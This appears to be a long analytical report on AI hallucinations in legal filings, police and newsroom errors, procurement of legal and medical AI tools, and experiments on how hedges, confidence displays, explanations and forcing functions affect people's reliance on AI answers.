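In a Québec arbitration, the arbitrator relied on authorities that did not exist. Charlotin lists four fabricated cases and one scholarly work. The Tribune reports that the citations led to completely different judgments. The Québec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (2026) reports that the court found the invented cases central to the arbitrator's reasoning. A Québec court can't overturn an award just because its reasoning is weak, so an award based on a mistaken reading of real cases would probably have stood. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* notes that the use of AI was not in itself the reason for annulment.

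Both decisions may have reached the right result. Payne's request might fail again on genuine authorities, and the care provider had missed its deadline by years. But the parties did not get decisions whose stated reasons they could check and contest. The Québec case also shows that the losing side is most likely to find a fake citation, since the side that raised the problem had lost and had more than a million dollars at stake.

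### Legal products and search results

Some lawyers trusted AI tools made for their profession. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's AI tool CoCounsel. Vaquill quotes the court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Later that month, courts sanctioned lawyers in three cases where Charlotin lists the tool as CoCounsel, Lexis+ Protégé or LexisNexis. The filings contained one, three and seven fabricated cases respectively, and the lawyers had to pay between $1,001 and $2,500.

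Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These figures can't show which kind of tool is safer, because they don't account for how much lawyers use each. They also depend partly on what lawyers tell the court, and a lawyer in trouble may prefer to name a respected legal product. Researchers have directly measured error rates well above zero in legal products.

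A person can also rely on an AI without choosing to use one. In November 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quoted a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who had cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. If the report is right, the prosecutor may have extended her trust in ordinary search results to the AI's answer.

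### What the case counts can show

Each decision in the database is good evidence that someone filed AI output without checking it properly. The total is much weaker evidence of how common this is, because it depends on three things:

cases recorded = AI-assisted filings × share with an unchecked false citation × share of those that a court notices and writes about

Suppose that in one year people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents, 2% contain an unchecked false citation, and courts mention 20% of those in written decisions. The database gains 400 cases. The next year people file 300,000, 1% contain an unchecked false citation, and courts mention 40% of those. The database gains 1,200 cases, three times as many, although people have become half as likely to make the error.

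The numbers in this example are invented, but the use of AI in legal work has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, used AI on the job in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. KQED reports in *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. Shah and Levy found, in a working paper described by the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, that self-represented cases in US federal courts have increased since generative AI arrived, and that the parties in them file more documents.

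Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by a company that sells software to law firms, estimates a rate of about one in 41,000 by dividing about 955 documented US cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023. Clio acknowledges that this counts only the errors someone caught. The denominator is also wrong for this purpose because it includes every case in which nobody used AI. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but the database can't show whether he is.

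Researchers can check every reference in a large collection of scientific papers instead of waiting for someone to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. That is at least 0.13% of the year's references, and probably more, since the 111 million include earlier years. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these. If courts are similar, the database misses most fabricated citations, but opposing lawyers have a stronger motive to check citations than most reviewers do.

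The number of new cases seems to have fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

Some of this fall is probably due to a delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, so the other 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. The database listed only 712 cases in late December, so Charlotin seems to have found about 230 of the earlier cases after that. The counts for the most recent quarters may grow in the same way. Judges may also have stopped writing about a familiar problem, or the errors may have become harder to notice.

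The evidence on the models themselves is mixed. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models the same roughly 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than those GPT-4o models, with a hallucination rate of 6.57%. Newer models also gave more citations per document and cited less familiar cases, which take longer to verify. These results are already dated, and models released since then may be much better.

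### Misplaced trust, time pressure or carelessness

People who file a fake citation may have believed it was real, run out of time to check it, or not cared enough to check. Only the first explanation clearly supports the idea that convincing output creates unearned trust.

The lawyers' own explanations vary. Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be inaccurate. She also points to heavy caseloads, health problems, caring for relatives, and reliance on co-counsel or junior staff. Less plausibly, one lawyer blamed viruses and malware on his computer, and another falsely blamed an intern. All these accounts come from people hoping for a lighter penalty, who had reason to claim ignorance rather than admit carelessness.

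Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again, and then cited more non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence. Ignorance of the risk can't explain those new citations. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one of her cases, including one involved in four within 30 days, though some of those filings may have predated the first complaint.

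Training did not prevent fabricated quotations in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and did not verify the citations. When opponents pointed out the fabricated quotations, he filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

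He must have known that AI can invent things. But someone can know this in general and still believe a particular citation, especially after good experiences with a tool. Suppose a lawyer checks ten citations from an LLM that invents 6.57% of them, the rate measured for GPT-5.1. If the errors are independent, all ten have a 51% chance of being genuine. The lawyer might then stop checking, although a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one invented citation.

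Time pressure can also make lawyers rely more on trust. A lawyer with an hour left before a deadline will probably skip checking whatever looks least likely to be wrong, such as a complete citation with a fitting quotation. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking it oneself.

Court decisions can't show how much the appearance of the citations mattered. Nobody knows whether the same lawyers would have checked citations with odd formatting, or whether they were already filing junior colleagues' citations without reading them. If a lawyer never checks citations, polished formatting isn't the reason the fabricated ones got through. The cases are therefore strong evidence that lawyers relied on the citations without checking them, but only suggestive evidence that surface quality was the cause.

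### Why sanctions have not stopped it

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, expected the publicity around *Mata* to deter many lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, he called that assumption naive.

Penalties have since grown. Bloomberg Government reports that a New York judge said in April 2025 that they usually ranged from $1,500 to $5,000, and that an Illinois firm and one of its partners later had to pay their opponents $59,500. The largest amount Vaquill found for a US lawyer was $110,204 in an Oregon case, where the court said that deleting the fake cases but keeping their statements of law amounted to a cover-up. A Colorado lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days.

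Most penalties are far smaller. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers list a payment above $1, with a median of $3,000, and 116 list a professional sanction. If one bad filing in ten led to a $3,000 payment, the average cost would be $300 per bad filing, which may be less than the value of the time a lawyer saves by not checking. This estimate leaves out embarrassment and lost clients, which could matter more than the money. But a lawyer who believes the citations are real has no reason to weigh any of these consequences.

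Courts also tend to be more lenient with people who admit their mistakes. Belanger (2025), in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases and found that judges often described admitting to AI use as the simplest way to avoid or reduce a sanction. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer paid $2,500, and the Fifth Circuit said it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. This leniency encourages people to admit mistakes, which saves courts time, but it does less to encourage them to check citations before filing.

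Courts rarely sanction self-represented litigants, the largest group. Among Charlotin's entries from 22 April to 6 May 2026, half of the 18 involving lawyers recorded a monetary penalty, while none of the 28 involving self-represented litigants did. Sixteen of those litigants got a warning. Leniency is understandable when someone has no legal training and can't afford a lawyer. But many of these people will go to court only once, and others like them are unlikely to hear about the warning.

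## How organisations decide that an AI tool can be trusted

Some of the lawyers who filed invented cases had used products made for their profession, and probably assumed that somebody had tested them. Staff in hospitals, police forces and law firms are often in the same position, because their employer chose the tool. An organisation can run trials, hire experts and demand evidence from the seller, which a lone user can't. But it can also rely on the seller's claims, a benchmark score, a demonstration, staff satisfaction or the promise that a person will review the output, all of which can look good when the tool is unreliable.

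### Vendors' claims about legal research tools

Legal publishers tried to calm fears about hallucination when they began selling AI research tools in 2023. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and in early 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that Westlaw's tool reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to an LLM along with the question. Supplying an LLM with real cases makes it less likely to invent one, but the search can still return the wrong cases, and the LLM can misinterpret the cases it receives.

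In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't keep only the ones the tools got wrong. Some questions came from bar exams, others concerned points on which courts disagree, and 22 rested on a false premise, such as that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

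Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of legal research questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, working without a legal database, on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) therefore seemed to help, but it didn't eliminate hallucinations. Lexis+ AI also gave incomplete answers to 18% of the questions and Westlaw to 25%. Excluding those answers, the hallucination rates rise to about 21% and 44%. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to be wrong and gave lawyers more to check.

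The vendors objected to the study. A LexisNexis executive said that the researchers had not contacted the company and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. The first version of the study tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI rather than its Westlaw tool, and Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) quotes the company's complaint that this was the wrong tool for the questions. The researchers explained that Thomson Reuters had denied their repeated requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to Practice Source. When they later tested it, it hallucinated nearly twice as often as the others. Thomson Reuters then said that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy and that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask.

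Both sides could be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and found the Westlaw tool accurate on about 42% of them. They don't present their results as the error rate in ordinary use. If the tool gets 95% of routine questions right, and 9% of customers' questions are as hard as those in the study, its overall accuracy is about 90%. But lawyers most need help with difficult questions, and only the vendors know how often customers ask them.

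The study is now old. Charlotin, who runs the database of fabricated citations, says in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* that current tools are much better and that people who still quote the study's figures against vendors are foolish. He also shows that LexisNexis changed the title of a 2024 post from promising "Hallucination-Free" citations to promising "Trustworthy" ones, which is much harder to disprove. One lawyer defended a faulty filing by pointing to the original promise, and a court fined them $3,500.

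Newer tests give mixed results. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, while random guessing would get about half. A research tool that some of the researchers had helped to build scored 83%, which rose to 92% after they corrected omissions in the answer key, compiled by government lawyers. They did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so those scores may be somewhat too low.

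A test by the company Vals AI was more favourable. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), three legal AI products and ChatGPT were 79% to 81% accurate on 210 research questions, compared with 71% for lawyers working without AI. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products and did worse only at citing good authorities, although Thomson Reuters (2026) says that professional tools are much less prone to error than consumer ones.

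Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in the Vals test, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication, so a firm choosing between the biggest platforms would learn nothing about them from the results. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the field, found few independent evaluations of legal AI, each covering a narrow task. It also noted that evaluations appear slowly while the products change quickly.

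### What benchmark scores leave out

Even a sound benchmark usually reports how often a model is right on one attempt at each question. An organisation may ask a tool the same question thousands of times in slightly different words, and a tool with a high score may still answer inconsistently.

If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time and its errors are independent, it will be right five times in a row about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). In a benefits office, two people with the same circumstances could then get different advice. If the model instead fails on the same questions every time, it will still get 97% of questions right on all five attempts. Afane and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI sometimes gave different answers depending on whether they asked about a few selected states or all 50 at once, although its overall accuracy was about the same.

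A single score also doesn't show what kind of errors a tool makes. In Afane and colleagues' test, Westlaw's tool found 91% of the legal provisions, but about half of those it reported were wrong. Lexis+ AI made far fewer false reports but missed 71% of the provisions. Their accuracy differed by only six points, yet a lawyer who looked up every provision they listed would catch Westlaw's false reports and none of Lexis+ AI's omissions.

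Benchmarks also leave out the user. As the medical trials showed, an LLM can do well on complete case descriptions and still fail to help the people who consult it.

### How Ontario approved its AI scribes

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), an audit by the Auditor General of Ontario, Canada, describes in unusual detail how a public body chose AI products. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors from which health-care providers could buy AI scribes, which record medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes. The auditors examined how those vendors had qualified.

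Vendors first declared that their own products met the requirements. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points. The table shows some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Points available | Share of total | Average score of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

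Vendors needed 371 points in total to be approved, with no minimum for any single criterion. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, so it would still have passed with 393 if it had scored zero for accuracy.

For the accuracy test, each vendor produced notes from the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes. All 20 vendors' notes contained errors. Twelve named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine included invented material, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed this. Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one recording.

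These evaluators found the errors despite the notes' polish, but the scoring system gave accuracy so little weight that their findings hardly mattered. The institution based its trust on other things, above all whether a vendor had a local presence. That may be a reasonable aim of public purchasing, but it has little to do with whether the notes are right.

The test was also too small to support a decision about accuracy. A scribe that makes a serious error in 10% of its notes has an 81% chance of producing two in a row without one. With 30 recordings, its chance of making no serious errors would be about 4%.

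Vendors produced the notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. If a scribe writes an error-free note 30% of the time, five attempts have an 83% chance of including at least one. The auditors did not report that anyone had done this, and the vendors signed statements that they had not edited the notes. The auditors recommended mandatory live demonstrations, which would make it harder to select the best attempt. But a demonstration is a very small sample, and people watching one can judge a scribe's speed and layout more easily than its omissions.

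The agency accepted much else without checking it. Eleven of the approved vendors had supplied no outside security audit. Ontario's ministry for public services was similarly lax with a facial recognition system for online services. The vendor's own report had described its test group of 214 people as "too small", but the ministry did not deal with the problem.

Critics of the audit say the scribes have improved. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), pointed out that the evaluation covered products from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. A working group at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) also stressed how quickly the tools are changing. These objections weaken the audit as evidence about today's scribes, but the flaws in the scoring don't depend on the age of the software. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were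 the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, doctors who use scribes argue that the agency's reliance on unverified vendor claims was a bigger finding than the hallucinations.

The audit covers one purchasing programme in one province, so it can't show how other governments test AI before they buy it. It also didn't measure how many errors reached patients' records.

### Satisfied staff and finished work

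Organisations often ask staff whether they like a new tool, but people can like a tool even when they know it makes mistakes. Thomson Reuters says that customers who tried the Westlaw tool before its release were "extraordinarily positive even when they found inaccuracies themselves", because it saved them hours. A lawyer who checks the sources may reach the right answer sooner with an imperfect tool, but users' satisfaction can't reflect errors they don't notice.

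*From Process to Evidence* describes a study in which law professors generally preferred AI answers about contract law to answers from other professors. According to the review, asking experts which answers they prefer suited the study's educational purpose but is a poor way to measure reliability.

A better approach is to examine the work people produce with a tool. LLRX describes a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which 127 law students completed legal tasks. Work done with Vincent AI, a RAG-based legal product, had about the same hallucination rate as work done without AI. Students using o1-preview, an OpenAI model without RAG, did better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Both tools made students much more productive, so a survey about time saved might not have revealed the difference in hallucinations. The products date from late 2024, and practising lawyers may check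 their work differently from students, but any large employer could run a similar trial with its own staff.

### Human reviewers

When Ontario's auditors published their findings, the responsible minister replied that medical practitioners would always review the notes, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Doctors had guidelines telling them to do so, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. Even a signature would show only that a doctor had approved the note, and a doctor who has seen 30 patients may not remember whether one of them said everything the note contains.

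An AI error ended up in an official police report in England. West Midlands Police recommended banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a November 2025 match against Aston Villa. The force's report to the local Safety Advisory Group mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Microsoft Copilot had produced this error.

The force did not catch the error before sending the report to the group. The source of the error emerged only during an inquiry by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision* reports that by then the chief constable had repeatedly told Parliament that the force had not used AI. According to Firstpost, he had believed that the false match came from a Google search.

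Anyone could have checked the match against a fixture list. Nobody did, perhaps partly because it supported what the force already believed. Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports that confirmation bias affected the recommendation. The force also had to retract a claim, which nobody has attributed to AI, that Jewish representatives had backed the ban. The force might therefore have recommended a ban even without Copilot's error, and its readiness to accept convenient evidence was not limited to AI output.

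Newsrooms can miss such errors too. An AI tool summarised the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, and presented the summary as a quotation, which the New York Times printed. In a correction quoted by Willison (2026), the newspaper said that the reporter should have checked. Editors normally take quotation marks to mean that a reporter has copied someone's exact words, so an editor who trusted the reporter had little reason to look for the speech.

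Adding reviewers helps less when each relies on the one before. If three people each catch half of the errors that reach them, 12.5% of errors get through. If the second and third assume that the first has done the checking, and catch only 10% each, about 40% get through. The same thing can happen in court, where a judge may adopt a prosecutor's unchecked citations.

These case reports show that reviewers can miss AI errors that are easy to check, but not how often, because errors that reviewers catch rarely make the news. They also can't show whether reviewers missed the errors because of automation bias or because of haste, confirmation bias or ordinary trust in a colleague.

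### The cost of saying no

Organisations can also be too cautious. In the Vals test, lawyers working without AI got 29% of the questions wrong and took about 23 minutes over each, while the AI products got about 20% wrong and took seconds or minutes. Over 1,000 similar questions, a firm that banned the tools would spend nearly 390 hours and make about 90 more errors than a firm that relied on them. That comparison favours AI only if its errors are no more harmful than the lawyers' and no harder to spot, and lawyers did better on about a third of the question types.

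Human work can also contain hidden errors. The government lawyers who compiled Afane and colleagues' answer key spend more than six months a year on the survey, yet they had missed self-employment programmes or laws in five states. An organisation that rejects a tool for making any mistakes is holding it to a standard its own staff may not meet. However, the two commercial tools did so badly on the same questions that a cautious buyer would have been right to refuse them.

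Public evidence about refusals is limited, because an organisation that tests a product and rejects it has little reason to announce the decision. Restrictions are easier to find. West Midlands Police suspended its AI tool after the false match became known, according to the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). In April 2025, NHS England told health-care organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. Neither example shows whether the restriction prevented more harm than it caused.

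Staff may not use the tool their organisation approves. Ontario's public service had approved only Microsoft Copilot Chat for generative AI, but between April and August 2025 it accounted for 6% of staff's use of popular generative AI sites. The other 94% went to sites that the government had neither approved nor blocked. Careful testing of Copilot Chat would therefore have done little to make most of the answers staff received more reliable.

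## Tests of warnings, confidence signals and other interface changes

When staff use a tool that nobody at their organisation has tested, they can judge it by little except what they see on the screen. Researchers have tried adding hedges, coloured highlights, percentages, evidence and warnings, and making people wait or give their own answer first. Many of these changes lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but a useful change must also widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, without taking too much time or causing too much annoyance.

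### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people in the US answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

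| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct | Desire to use the AI (1 to 5) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 | 2.13 |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 | 2.10 |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 | 2.03 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | 1.57 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy without taking more time, though they made people less keen to use the system. The gain came from questions the AI got wrong, and accuracy on those it got right did not fall. The impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The AI was wrong half the time, so it is unsurprising that people without it were the most accurate.

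The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If these rates held for a better tool, random hedges would cause more wrong answers than they prevented once the tool was right more than about 74% of the time.

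### Colour-coded confidence

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments. In the first, 90 people had to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. People with an LLM search tool took about half as long as people with an ordinary search engine. But on a comparison that the LLM tended to get wrong, 47% of the LLM users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine users. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

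In the second experiment, three groups, 120 people in total, used an LLM tool. One group saw no highlighting, one saw measurements in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less, and one also saw the remaining measurements in green. On the difficult comparison, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. Accuracy on the easy comparisons stayed high in every group, so the colours did not discourage people from accepting correct answers. People rated the tool slightly lower with highlighting, but the differences could be due to chance.

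The colours worked by prompting people to search again. Among people who first asked the tool to compare the two cars directly, 5 of 24 made a meaningful follow-up search when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the difficult comparison. The extra searches took some time, but people made them mostly where they were useful.

This test was close to a best case for highlighting. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first on the difficult comparison, so errors usually appeared in red and a second search usually fixed them.

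Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlighting under less favourable conditions, along with two other remedies. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, without outside help. The table shows how often people switched to the advice when it differed from their first answer on the LSAT questions.

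| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Reasoning without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |

Highlighting mostly made people more doubtful of all the advice. They also spent longer on it and rated it less accurate and less helpful. Unlike the car buyers, they couldn't search again. The highlights marked words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability, but the errors in reasoning may have been elsewhere. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an earlier study of programmers in which highlighting code that was likely to need editing worked better than highlighting code to which the model had assigned a low probability.

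### How well models know when they are wrong

Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the interface flags 20 answers as doubtful. If the flags are random, they will fall on about 16 right answers and four wrong ones, so a user who rejects every flagged answer will lose about four right answers for each wrong one avoided. If the interface instead flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, it still flags 20 answers, but the same user will avoid 12 wrong answers and lose eight right ones.

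Confidence signals help only if the model's confidence differs between its right and wrong answers. In older models it did to some extent, which is why matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence helped people judge its answers. There is little evidence on newer models, and it is not encouraging. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers on LSAT questions. People who saw these probabilities answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answers.

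The researchers had chosen ten questions, of which ChatGPT-5 got four wrong, so the result doesn't show how well its confidence matches its accuracy in general. But it fits the finding that chatbots rated their confidence as high even when they underestimated psychiatric emergencies. ChatGPT-5 is also no longer current, and newer models may do better or worse.

More informative confidence signals can be valuable. The same paper describes an experiment on visual puzzles with a specialised neural network whose probabilities were more spread out. The researchers calculated that using the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart, and the person's answer otherwise, would have got 69.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. But they devised this comparison after the experiment, using those same people's answers,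 so it needs a new test.

### Confidence as a percentage

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found, in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, that improving the calibration of a model's probabilities did not noticeably change people's stated trust or how closely their decisions followed the predictions. They showed 150 people forecasts of rain and 175 people predictions of whether borrowers would repay loans. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome each time. The correction cut the model's average calibration error from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans.

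The uncorrected model was already fairly well calibrated, so there was little for people to notice, and with only 30 to 35 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Nizri and colleagues offer another explanation from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risk. It says that people act as if high probabilities were lower than stated and low ones higher:

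perceived probability = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value that earlier researchers had estimated for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. To make people act on a 79% chance, an interface would have to display about 90%. When the researchers exaggerated the calibrated probabilities in this way, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely in both tasks. Following predictions more closely doesn't necessarily mean deciding better, though. The displayed numbers are also false, so someone who compared them with the outcomes would find the tool overconfident.

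People respond to confidence percentages, even uninformative ones. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), an AI displayed high certainty for half of its right verdicts and half of its wrong ones, so its certainty was unrelated to correctness. Participants still used the verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. This suggests that people can't tell whether a confidence figure deserves their attention.

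### Explanations and evidence

An explanation can make users more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

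The experiment with LSAT questions had the opposite result. The AI was right on 60% of the questions, and each group had 20 students.

| Support | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
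| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. The LSAT results may have been better because the question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, whereas a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle is hard to compare with the picture. The participants were also science and engineering students who earned 10 shekels for each correct answer, so they had the skill and a reason to read carefully. Even so, they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

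Warren and colleagues asked 208 participants to judge eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw an AI's verdict and could open two evidence documents without leaving the page. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong |
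|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Participants could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often they used the verdicts. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. Explanations seem to have partly replaced reading, since 83% of the documents-only group opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with explanations.

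Participants checked far more often than in experiments where people had to follow links. However, everyone in this study had access to the evidence, so it can't show how much the evidence improved their decisions. The researchers also told participants to consider the documents reasonably reliable and didn't say where they came from. Some participants took statistics, another surface feature, as a sign of credibility. But sources did reduce acceptance of wrong answers in the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, which is some reason to think that evidence helps.

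### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing slows people down so that they think analytically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to the checklists and deliberate pauses that medicine and aviation use to interrupt snap judgments.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers first analysed these last three methods together, then compared them and found no significant differences between the three.

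When the AI named the wrong ingredient, 64% of people who saw its suggestion immediately agreed with it, compared with 48% of people in the forcing groups. In these cases, 27% of the forcing groups found the right ingredient, compared with 8% of people who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% of people without any AI. Across all the meals, the forcing groups did no better at identifying the ingredient (57% against 56%). These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, offsetting the gain when it was wrong.

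Forcing also made the system seem more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). People's stated trust and willingness to use the system fell only slightly, and those differences could be due to chance.

Bo and colleagues had everyone answer before seeing any advice, but the group that got ordinary advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice on the LSAT questions. Answering first is therefore not enough to prevent overreliance. Another version of the advice left out the final answer, so in the bean task people had to do the last calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. The gap between the two widened by only 4 points, and people took nearly twice as long, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate.

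### General disclaimers

Bo and colleagues tested a one-sentence reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem at hand. On the LSAT questions, it did better than the more elaborate remedies and took hardly any extra time, though people rated the advice as less helpful. The same sentence followed every answer, so it couldn't show which ones were wrong. If the effect is real, the reminder must have made people read more critically.

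There are reasons to doubt the LSAT result. Each percentage in the table comes from roughly 90 decisions, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) in a study that made many comparisons. It also did not recur in the bean task, where the reminder reduced the share of people who fully adopted bad advice from 32% to 21%, but also reduced the share who fully adopted good advice from 47% to 39%, so it mostly made people more cautious.

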